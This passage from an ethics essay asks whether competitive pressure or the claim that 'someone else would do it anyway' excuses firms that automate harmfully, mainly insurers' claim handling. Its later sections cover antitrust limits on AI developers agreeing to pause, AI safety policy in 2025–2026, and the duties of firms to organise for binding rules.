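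Green is wary of how people use the condition about harm to others. He calls it the *Judenrat* condition, after the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose members often argued that by cooperating they could prevent something worse. He thinks their reasoning was valid but usually turned out to be tragically mistaken. Managers who say they automated badly to keep an even worse company from taking over the market should therefore have to show that this was likely to happen otherwise.

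The first insurer to hand disputed claims to software shows the others that it can be done and gives them a reason to follow. When the twentieth and last insurer does so, it has no others left to encourage. The last insurer may therefore have a defence that the first did not, even if each does the same thing to its claimants.

Silver and Garofalo discuss a similar distinction that the philosopher Gregory Kavka made in 1983. Kavka thought a firm could break a rule defensively, to avoid a disadvantage when others were breaking it, but not offensively, to gain an advantage over firms that kept it. Heath objected that in such conflicts everybody regards their own actions as defensive and everybody else's as offensive. For example, a firm that automates first can always claim it acted defensively because its rivals were about to automate.

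Silver and Garofalo answer that we can look at the market instead of the managers' state of mind. If the first firm to adopt a technology gains no lasting advantage over the second, it could have waited to see what its rivals did. If the first would win most of the customers for good, waiting might have put it out of business, so even the first firm could have an excuse. The test is sensible, but a firm that wants to move first can usually find a consultant to support the claim that it had to.

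### The train robbery

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg described a different kind of pressure in his 1968 essay "Collective Responsibility". One armed man robs a railway carriage full of passengers. If they all rushed at him, he might shoot one or two, but the rest would overpower him and keep their property. Instead they all hand it over. Feinberg thought that only a hero could be expected to lead the charge, so we cannot blame any one passenger for staying in his seat, even though the passengers together had the power to resist.

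The passengers in Feinberg's example could all resist at once, but anyone who stands up alone will probably be shot. Firms are in a similar position when their refusal to automate depends on joint restraint. Feinberg's verdict therefore supports excusing a firm that would have gone bankrupt by refusing alone. That all the firms could have refused together does not show that any one of them should have refused alone.

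But the passengers had only moments to decide and no chance to make a plan. Competing firms may have months, and their managers can write to one another or to the government. If the same man robbed the same train every Friday, we would begin to wonder why the regular passengers had done nothing to stop him.

The passengers also lose their own money. Suppose the robber instead told each of them to hand over the purse of a child sleeping in the next seat. A passenger who obeyed at gunpoint would still have an excuse, but he would have to justify keeping any of the money. When an insurer automates badly, the claimants bear much of the harm while the insurer keeps the savings.

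Feinberg raised the possibility that a group can be at fault even though none of its members is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a notion of this kind, on which blame attaches to the group and does not come from the free will of separate individuals. Even if it makes sense to blame the passengers as a group in this way, it would not follow that each of them was to blame.

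### Flick and Krupp

After the Second World War, American military tribunals at Nuremberg tried German industrialists whose factories had used forced labour. Several defendants pleaded necessity, saying that the Nazi state had left them no choice, so the judges had to decide how much a businessman's fear can excuse. Their crimes were far worse than anything an insurer is likely to do with software, and the pressure on them came from a dictatorship, not from competitors.

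Friedrich Flick controlled a large coal and steel concern. In December 1947 the tribunal accepted that the state had imposed the labour programme on his companies, and that its police would have savagely punished anyone who obstructed it. On this ground it acquitted four of the six defendants of the forced labour charge. It convicted Flick and his colleague Bernhard Weiss because they had asked for more than the state required of them. With Flick's approval, Weiss had sought a larger quota of freight cars for one of their plants to build, and had helped to obtain Russian prisoners of war for the work.

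In July 1948 another tribunal rejected the same plea from Alfried Krupp and other officials of his family's arms company. The judges found that the firm had been eager to use forced labour, so the state had not overcome anyone's will. Like the people in Frankfurt's examples, the defendants did what they wanted to do and later pointed to a threat. If they had resisted, Krupp might have lost his plant and the others their jobs, but the judges did not think these losses could justify the defendants' decision to spare themselves at the expense of workers who had no choice.

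The two judgments are compatible. The four men acquitted in the Flick case had reason to fear for their lives or liberty, whereas the Krupp tribunal weighed the loss of property and positions against the enslavement of other people. If losing a factory could not excuse enslavement, even certain bankruptcy cannot excuse every wrong. But the judgments leave open whether it can excuse a much smaller one.

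### When the excuse holds

The more harm a firm does to avoid a loss, the worse that loss must be to excuse the firm. An insurer facing bankruptcy might have an excuse for letting software settle claims for cracked windscreens, even if the software made more mistakes than people did. The same insurer would have a far weaker excuse for letting unreliable software refuse to pay for cancer treatment. If the insurer only faced having to pay a smaller dividend, it would have no excuse in either case, since its shareholders can live with less.

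The excuse also covers only the automation the firm needed to survive. Suppose an insurer must save £4 million a year to stay in business, and could save £5 million by automating small claims or £9 million by automating all claims. If it automates them all, it has, like Flick, gone further than the pressure on it required, and the threat of bankruptcy does not excuse what it does to people with large claims.

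A firm should also have looked for other ways to survive the competition. In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, Hughes suggests that honest companies whose competitors cut prices by breaking the law might sue, press for stricter enforcement, shame the offender in public, reduce other costs or persuade customers to pay more for their brand. An insurer could try most of these, although it could sue only if its rivals had broken a law. Hughes thinks a business must sometimes accept failure if none of them works. He argues, for example, that it may not evade taxes to survive, because tax law helps to settle who owns what. But he thinks self-preservation may justify breaking some other laws.

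Firms might also agree among themselves to hold back, but this can be legally risky. Claassen and Gerbrandy (2018), in *Doing Good Together*, note that if competition law aims only at economic welfare, such agreements are suspect because they may raise prices. An insurer whose lawyers advised against a pact could still do what Heath requires and ask the government for a rule that binds everyone. Silver and Garofalo observe that such lobbying rarely costs enough to put a firm at a disadvantage. The Staffordshire potters asked for a binding rule in 1863. A company has not really tried to get such a rule if it asks for one publicly while paying a trade association to oppose it.

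Finally, a firm's excuse is weaker if it helped to create the pressure. English courts generally refuse the defence of duress to a man who chose to join a violent gang and then committed a crime because the gang threatened him. An insurer that started a price war by automating its claims, and now cannot afford to rehire its adjusters, is in a somewhat similar position. Rehiring them now may well bankrupt it, but its customers can still blame it for dismissing the adjusters when it was making a comfortable profit and none of its rivals had automated.

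## The argument that someone else would do it anyway

The insurer that would still earn £7 million a year with human adjusters cannot plausibly say that competition forced it to automate. But its managers can say that refusing would have been pointless, because rivals would have taken the business and their software would have rejected the same claims. Even a rich company in no danger can use this replacement argument because, unlike the plea of compulsion, it concerns what a refusal would do for other people rather than what it would cost the firm.

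The two arguments often rest on the same fact, because when a firm loses money by refusing, it is usually because rivals take its customers. But either argument can hold without the other. If only one company in the world could build a certain weapon, and it would go bankrupt without the contract, it could plead compulsion but could not say that someone else would build the weapon. An arms dealer with plenty of other orders could not plead compulsion for selling rifles to a dictator, but could say that someone else would sell them if six other dealers would gladly do so.

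Managers can also use the replacement argument to justify what the firm did, not just to excuse it. If customers would have fared just as badly without the firm, its managers may conclude that it did nothing wrong and owes nobody an apology.

### Glover's bandits

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), treating it as one of several arguments that a single person's act is insignificant. He thought that most of us do not take it very seriously in particular cases, but that it is very hard to challenge, especially for anyone who believes we should decide what to do mainly by comparing consequences.

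Glover's best-known example is about acts whose effects are too small to notice. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a plate of a hundred baked beans. In the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. A week later, each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and the villagers go as hungry as they did the week before. But in the passage that Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", since nobody can tell the difference one bean makes.

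Glover answered with his Principle of Divisibility. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains that the principle counts each bandit's harm as a fraction of the whole instead of as zero. The bandits took 10,000 beans in total, so each is responsible for 100 beans, or one lunch.

This principle is a good reply to an insurer that says its own errors are too few to matter, but it is less help against the replacement argument. If one bandit had stayed at home, every villager would have kept one bean. But if another bandit had been waiting to take his place, the villagers would have lost that bean anyway. The principle divides a group's harm among its members, but it does not settle whether it matters that any one of them could have been replaced.

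### Williams and the chemist

Bernard Williams thought it can matter a great deal who does a thing. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), he described George, a chemist who badly needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. An older colleague tells him that if he turns the job down, it will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. If only consequences matter, George should obviously accept.

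Williams objected that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, which we don't have for what others do. He also thought that we attack George's integrity if we expect him to drop the convictions he has built his life around whenever other people's plans make that useful. Williams thought we must consider integrity when deciding what to do, though he did not think it always outweighs consequences.

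The point about integrity fits an adjuster or a director better than it fits a company, which has no life to build around its convictions. The point about whose act it was does apply to companies. A burglar must return stolen silver even if another burglar would have taken it. Similarly, if an insurer rejects a valid claim, the claimant can demand payment from that insurer, whatever its rivals would have done.

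Another reply appeals to fairness. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) reports that Glover distinguished a person who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, from a person who does not vote, which adds to nobody's work. According to the notes, though, it can be unfair not to do one's part even if nobody else has to do more. So if nineteen insurers have agreed to keep their adjusters, the twentieth may treat them unfairly by automating, even if it wins too few customers for them to notice. But this reply is weak if no other firm is refusing to automate.

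### When competition weakens a firm's scruples

Economists call the argument that "someone else will" do it the replacement logic or the replacement excuse. In *Incentives and Ethics*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2019) cite banks that sell toxic products and doctors who overprescribe dangerous drugs, and say that the excuse has "impeccable logic" for people who judge acts by their consequences. More competition would therefore seem to make firms behave worse, since more rivals are ready to step in.

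Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2024, argue that usually it will not. In their model, each firm chooses a price and a level of ethical conduct, *a*. It cares about its profit, but also about the effects of its conduct on society, to which it gives a weight α. It chooses the level of *a* at which

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

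Here W′ is the social benefit, per unit sold, of behaving slightly better, and c′ is the extra cost per unit. φ′ is the price cut needed to keep customers who dislike the better conduct, and it is negative if customers like it. The equation does not include the number of rivals or how readily customers switch, so the intensity of competition does not affect how ethically the firm behaves.

This result depends on three assumptions:

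- **Consequentialism.** The firm values good conduct in proportion to how much it sells. It counts two tons of pollution as twice as bad as one.
- **Flexible prices.** The firm can change its price to make up for a change in its conduct.
- **Constant returns.** The cost of behaving better rises in proportion to output.

Suppose that two insurers have 50,000 customers each. Customers like instant decisions and overlook the risk that software will wrongly reject their claims, so keeping a person in charge of claims puts them off as much as a £2 price rise. Suppose also that adjusters cost no more than software. The table shows what an insurer would lose by keeping its adjusters without changing its price.

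| Market | Customers lost for every £1 on the price | Profit per customer | Loss from keeping adjusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers slow to switch | 1,000 | £50 | 2,000 × £50 = £100,000 |
| Customers quick to switch | 10,000 | £5 | 20,000 × £5 = £100,000 |
| Customers quick to switch, but a regulator fixes the price | 10,000 | £50 | 20,000 × £50 = £1,000,000 |

In the more competitive market, ten times as many customers leave, but the insurer loses a tenth as much profit on each because competition has already lowered its margins. If it is free to set prices, the insurer could also keep all its customers by charging £2 less, which would again cost £100,000 in either market. If its managers would pay £3 to protect each customer from the software, they value keeping the adjusters at £150,000 and will keep them in both markets. If they would pay only £1, they will automate in both.

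In the third market, the insurer cannot cut its price, so it would lose £1 million, and managers with the same scruples would automate. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that competition weakens ethical conduct when prices are fixed and customers prefer the worse conduct. It improves conduct at fixed prices when customers prefer the better conduct.

Competition can also do harm when rivals differ in their scruples. Suppose it has cut the profit on each policy to £1 and the other insurer has automated. An insurer that kept its adjusters and charged £2 less would lose £1 on every customer. Dewatripont and Tirole find that if firms have to break even and customers prefer the worse conduct, very intense competition brings every firm down to the level of the least scrupulous one. They call this a race to the ethical bottom. A single profit-seeking entrant could start one in an industry made up entirely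 of non-profits.

*The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) maintains that competition helps less ethical suppliers replace highly ethical ones. Dewatripont and Tirole describe a similar effect, so the disagreement is partly about how typical it is. Baland (2026) points out that their argument assumes customers can observe a firm's conduct perfectly, which few buyers of insurance can. Dewatripont and Tirole do consider customers who only sometimes learn how a firm behaves. Firms then behave less well if good conduct would have attracted customers, but the intensity of competition still doesn't affect their conduct.

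Under the model, most managers therefore have less of an excuse than they might expect. A firm with weak scruples would have automated even with little competition. A firm with strong scruples and a ruthless rival may be unable to act on its scruples, but its defence is then that refusing would ruin it, which is again a plea of compulsion.

People seem to care whether their own choice is decisive. Dewatripont and Tirole describe an experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) in which a person could take €10 and let a laboratory mouse be killed, or give up the money and save it. In another version, the mouse had a chance of surviving only if all eight people in a group gave up the money, and many more people took the money. By contrast, when Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) had sellers choose between a clean product and a cheaper polluting one, more competition did not make them care less about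 the people harmed by the pollution.

### How much of the work rivals take up

People who argue that someone else would do it anyway often exaggerate how readily competitors would replace a firm that refused. Gleeson claimed that competitors would have taken over Allied Irish Banks' lending within a week. To do so, they would have needed to offer nearly the same loans, have the money to make them, and be willing to lend at once. Dewatripont and Tirole note that replacement is only partial when suppliers differ from one another. There is no replacement if rivals have already decided how much to produce and cannot produce more.

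Suppose a group of employers offers a rich insurer a contract to settle 100,000 disputed claims a year with software that wrongly rejects one more claim in every hundred than people do. If the insurer accepts, there will be 1,000 more wrongful rejections a year. If it declines, rivals will automate 80,000 of the claims, and the employers will keep the other 20,000 with their own staff. That would mean 800 more wrongful rejections instead of 1,000, so declining prevents 200 a year.

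Whether preventing 200 wrongful rejections a year justifies declining the contract depends on how much the insurer would give up and what the claims are for. If the contract would have earned the insurer £600,000 a year, declining means giving up £3,000 for each wrongful rejection prevented. That is a lot to pay if the claims are for cracked windscreens, but not if they are for cancer treatment.

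Rivals also need time to hire staff and install equipment. If they take six months to start, they will handle only 40,000 of the claims in the first year, and the insurer will have prevented 600 wrongful rejections instead of 200. Over three years it will have prevented 1,000 out of 3,000. Even if rivals eventually took all the work, a six-month delay would prevent 500. A delay is worth more if somebody uses it, for instance to correct the software or pass a law.

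But a refusal can make things worse. If the rivals' software wrongly rejected 1.5 more claims in every hundred than people did, it would cause 1,200 additional wrongful rejections a year once it was ready, 200 more than if the insurer had accepted. Anthropic's argument that the world might be less safe if only careful developers paused has the same form. The argument is serious, but it depends on how much worse the replacement would be. In this example, the rivals' software would have to wrongly reject more than 1.25 extra claims in every hundred before declining led to more wrongful rejections than accepting in a normal year. A firm that wants the contract has a reason to overestimate its rivals' error rate, because a high estimate would justify accepting.

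The argument cannot show that it would be pointless for all the firms to refuse. If only six firms could do the work, each may be right that another would take it, but nobody would do it if all six refused.

### The responsibility void

If we accepted the replacement argument from every firm, we might find that twenty firms had together done serious harm and that none of them was responsible for any of it. This would be a responsibility void, a bad collective outcome for which no individual member can be held responsible. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees have studied when such voids occur. On their account, roughly, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

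1. It made a causal contribution to the outcome.
2. It had an alternative that would have lowered its contribution, or the chance that it would contribute.
3. It knew enough about what it was doing and what might follow.

Suppose the only college that trains adjusters will close if at least twelve of the twenty insurers automate. All twenty do, and it closes. No insurer could have saved it by refusing alone, so each may say that it did not cause the closure.

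Braham and van Hees use a different test of causal contribution. Under it, an act contributes to an outcome if it belongs to some set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that act. Any twelve insurers, but no fewer, were enough to close the college. Every insurer belongs to some such twelve, so every insurer contributed. The second condition requires only that an insurer could have avoided helping to close the college, even if it could not have saved it. An insurer that could have kept its adjusters and stayed in business meets this condition. It meets the third if its managers knew, say from the college's published accounts, that the college depended on the industry's fees.

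The claim that a refusal would have made no difference may also hold only in hindsight. Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which many people's acts together have a bad result but no single act seems to make a difference. When the insurers decided, each might have thought there was a 5 per cent chance that exactly eleven others would automate. If closing the college would lead to 2,000 bad decisions on claims, an insurer that automated could expect to add 100 on average.

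The rich insurer that accepts the employers' contract meets the conditions more clearly. It rejected the claims, while its rivals were only ready to do so. Had it declined, it would have contributed nothing, and it could have checked the error rate before signing. Declining would have done less good because others would have taken the work, but that does not make anyone else responsible for the insurer's own rejections.

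There is also no responsibility void if only three of the twenty insurers could have kept their human adjusters and none did. Any insurer that knew it could have been one of the three meets the conditions for being responsible for leaving customers with no human adjuster at any insurer.

A void could arise if none of the insurers could have known the college was at risk. It could also arise if refusing alone would have bankrupted each of them, assuming a ruinous alternative does not count for the second condition. The insurers would then be like the passengers in Feinberg's railway carriage. But this requires that refusing would have been ruinous for each insurer when it decided, which would not be true of the one that started the price war.

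## Who is responsible for the conditions of competition

An insurer that would have gone bankrupt if it had kept its adjusters may have a good excuse for automating. Its customers can still ask who maintains the market conditions under which no insurer can afford to have people judge claims. Cohen thought the structure of capitalism lasts because people, especially state officials, act to sustain it.

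The insurance market depends on officials in much the same way. Judges enforce the contract under which an insurer rents its software, and legislators have decided that shareholders in a failed insurer lose only what they put in. Legislators could also change what insurers compete over. If the law required insurers to have every rejected claim reviewed by a person with enough time and information, an insurer could keep adjusters for that work without losing customers to a rival that had dismissed its own.

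Legislators who let insurers compete usually want lower premiums, whereas Cohen's gaoler wanted to keep people locked up. But people can also be answerable for conditions they did not create if they could change them. If a woman with a spare key walked past the locked room and did nothing, she would owe the prisoners a better explanation than that someone else had installed the door.

### The Staffordshire potters

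The twenty-six pottery firms that asked for a limit on children's hours in 1863 sent their request to the Children's Employment Commission, a government inquiry. That September the magazine Once a Week described two thousand boys who had started work with clay between the ages of six and ten. They arrived at six in the morning, lit the fires and swept out the stoves, small rooms as hot as an oven when in use. They breathed in clay dust as they swept.

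The firms had good reason to doubt that a private pact would work. Many small and medium-sized potteries competed in the district, so a pact among the twenty-six firms would have left many competitors out. The courts might not have enforced it either. In *Hilton v Eckersley* (1855), English judges refused to enforce a bond in which Lancashire mill owners had promised to follow the majority's decisions on wages and hours, because the bond restrained trade.

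In *Capital*, Marx describes a pact that harmed some of its own members. The cotton manufacturers of Blackburn agreed to work shorter hours for a fixed period, which ended in late 1871. The richer ones took advantage of the fall in output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money to support it.

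Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts in 1864, which restricted younger children to half a day's work. According to Marx, earthenware did not become more expensive to make, and exports in 1865 were above the average of the previous three years. So the potters were probably right that they could bear a limit if it applied to everyone.

At least one firm might have been able to afford a limit on children's work on its own. Wedgwood had a famous name, and its customers might have paid a little more for a plate. The firms had also had some twenty years to ask for a law, since a government inquiry had described the children's work in the early 1840s. Their request is good evidence of what they wanted in 1863, but it does not excuse what they did before then.

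### When the law forbids a pact

The Victorian judges only refused to enforce a pact, but modern competition authorities can punish firms for making one. The law itself therefore helps prevent firms from jointly holding back.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to restrict output, and a pact to stop developing AI models might be one of these. The risk depends on how the developers arrange to pause when a model fails a safety test:

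| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because the developers have agreed to nothing |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Intermediate, because one developer's failed test still holds back the others |
| The developers promise one another to pause | High, because a court may condemn the promise automatically |

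Felstead points out that inspections and penalties make a pact more likely to hold, but also help a prosecutor prove it exists. The developers might not be able to defend the pact on safety grounds. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A company that lost a private suit could have to pay three times the damage.

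Guidance from the authorities would help, but they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Uncertainty alone can deter cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their own companies' lawyers for the lack of joint work on security.

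In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson told people to be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver for its existing safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

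Amodei and Lehane could both be right, because they may have been thinking of different conversations. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that existing law probably lets developers warn each other about security flaws, as companies already do with other cyber threats. An agreement on when to release models, or how fast to improve them, is much closer to an ordinary cartel. But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for an exemption broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown.

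In July, U.S. senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce certain security risks. These include AI systems that help people make biological weapons, escape human control, or improve themselves in ways that make such dangers more likely. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in advance. If anyone sued them, they would have to prove that reducing the risk was practically their only purpose. This could be difficult for a leading developer if the agreement would also help it keep its lead.

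Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, lawyers were still debating whether developers needed one. The Schiff-Banks bill would not help our insurers anyway, because it does not cover the risk of wrongly rejected claims.

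The European Union prohibits similar agreements under Article 101 of its founding treaty, but permits those that improve products or production, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough of it in place. The article has no separate exception for safety. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement between washing machine manufacturers to stop selling the least energy-efficient models. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* mentions the carmakers' fine in its discussion of the AI developers' plans.

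A European pact to keep human adjusters would be more like the washing-machine agreement, because the insurers would be promising to do better than the law required. They would still have to show that customers gained more from human judgement than they paid in higher premiums. A pact to stop developing new products would be harder to defend, because delay helps customers only if it makes the eventual product safer.

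Competition law therefore gives firms a real reason not to make a private pact, but they can still ask for a law, as the Staffordshire potters did. Since 1961 the US Supreme Court has generally allowed competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would restrain trade. As Felstead observes, if a statute required developers to stop when a model became too dangerous, the companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring with one another.

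### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

The US government can stop an AI company. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, then lifted the controls at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But it had not used its powers to make all the leading developers slow down together.

President Trump also tried to stop states from regulating the industry. In December 2025 he ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, although the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that White House pressure derailed an AI bill in Utah, and that 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to object to such pressure.

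On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four commitments:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outsider checks them too.
4. A committee of the company's board oversees the process and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

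The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes, though it allows the commitments to be made law later. Asked why the rules were not tougher, Trump replied that the executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

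None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. They also may not do much to build trust between rivals, because the auditors report to each company's own board. Even if OpenAI were willing to slow down as long as it could see Google doing the same, a confidential report to Google's directors would not show it that. Trump told the audience that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. If he believes that, he has little reason to make all the companies slow down.

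Congress and the states have mostly worked on disclosure and auditing rules. California requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bill two House members introduced in July 2026, would create similar duties nationally (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After the Democrats won both chambers in November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Such laws would make it easier for companies to check on each other but would not require anyone to slow down.

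### Lobbying for and against rules

AI companies and the people who run them have spent heavily to influence these laws. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to oppose candidates who favoured strict state rules on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. OpenAI's own spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

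A company's position can also change from one bill to the next. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks, arguing that the federal government should deal with them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic later helped shape laws in New York and Illinois. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that by September 2026 OpenAI also supported the federal framework that Trahan and Jay Obernolte had proposed.

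Trade associations also lobby. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the association's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of this would come from taxes on the growth the association expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on its own assumptions.

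### Whether an opponent of the rule can plead competition

Suppose an insurer says it would gladly keep its adjusters if its rivals had to keep theirs. Parliament then considers a bill that would require every insurer, foreign or domestic, to have a person properly review each rejected claim. If the insurer pays lobbyists to defeat the bill, we have good reason to doubt what it said. The bill would bind its rivals too, as the insurer said it needed, yet the insurer evidently prefers to go on automating.

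An insurer might have a better reason to oppose a particular bill. If the bill exempted foreign companies that could serve the whole market, it might bankrupt every insurer that obeyed. If it required only a signature on each rejection, it would add costs without giving anyone control. But the insurer can then propose an amendment. Likewise, a company that opposes a state law because it wants a federal one should be working for the federal law, not just against the state one.

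If the bill fails, keeping the adjusters may still bankrupt the insurer that opposed it, and Cohen's test would then count the insurer as forced to automate. But its excuse would be weaker, because it helped to maintain the competitive pressure it now complains about. The insurer might reply that the bill would have failed anyway. That could reduce its share of the blame for the bill's defeat, but it would not show that the insurer had wanted to keep its adjusters.

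It is not always clear who is responsible for a lobbying position. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future were his own and are only weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted. A member of a trade association may disagree with the association on a particular bill, but it can say so publicly.

We should also be careful about giving companies credit for supporting rules. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere objected to Amodei's proposal because he did not want "a small group of commercially aligned companies" to write the rules. A large developer may support a rule because small rivals could not afford to obey it. A firm's support is better evidence of its motives when the rule would cost it a lot.

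### The duty to organise

Firms that cannot refuse alone, and have no law to bind them, could still try to bring about joint restraint. If they have no organisation, it is hard to say whether we can blame them for not trying. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970) that we sometimes can.

In one of Held's cases, one of seven strangers in a subway carriage attacks another. The rest could easily stop him together, but they sit and watch until the victim dies. Held thought that when any reasonable person could see what to do, even a random collection of people can be responsible for not doing it. In another case, three passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building. They could free him together, but they disagree about how, and he dies while they argue. Because the right method was not obvious, Held did not blame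 them for failing to use it, but she thought they could be responsible for not forming a group that could decide on one.

AI developers and our insurers are more like the three passers-by. They may agree that some restraint would be good but disagree about whether to limit the size of models, the speed of releases or the decisions that machines may make. On Held's view, this disagreement would not excuse them for failing to set up a way to settle it.

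In "Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties" (2013), Stephanie Collins agreed with Lawford-Smith that a group with no way of making decisions cannot have duties. But she argued that each person in it can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could act, while responding to what the others do. An insurer might first write to the other nineteen, with its lawyers' approval, and propose a joint request for a law. If fifteen reply, it should help to draft the request. If nobody replies, it has probably done its part for now and can try the regulator instead.

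In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young based a similar duty on taking part in a harmful structure. She argued that people who buy clothes made in sweatshops may have broken no rule, but they help to sustain the system that produces the clothes, and so share a responsibility to work with others to change it. How much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act collectively. By this standard, an insurer with 40 per cent of the market and a seat on the trade association's board would have a greater responsibility than a small one struggling to pay its staff.

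Critics object that such duties are too vague to be a basis for blame. An insurer may not know whether one letter to the regulator is enough or whether it must spend a million pounds on a campaign. Young partly avoided the objection by separating responsibility from blame. She wanted people to look ahead to what they could change, and thought that blaming them for the past usually makes them defensive. In the foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum replied that if someone had a responsibility to act last year and did nothing, we can blame her for it this year.

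People can clearly breach many ordinary duties whose exact requirements are uncertain. Nobody can say exactly how often a son should visit his elderly mother, and one who goes every fortnight may be doing enough. But if he lives nearby, is on good terms with her and has not visited in ten years, that uncertainty does not excuse him. Similarly, an insurer that ignored every invitation to discuss a common rule, and paid to defeat every such rule proposed in Parliament, has not done enough by any reasonable standard. We can blame it for that without blaming it for all 20,000 wrongful rejections, since even its best efforts to get a rule adopted might have failed.

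Legislators have less excuse for claiming that their responsibility is vague. They already have a procedure for making decisions and the power to bind every firm in the country, so they don't have to work out who should organize the group.
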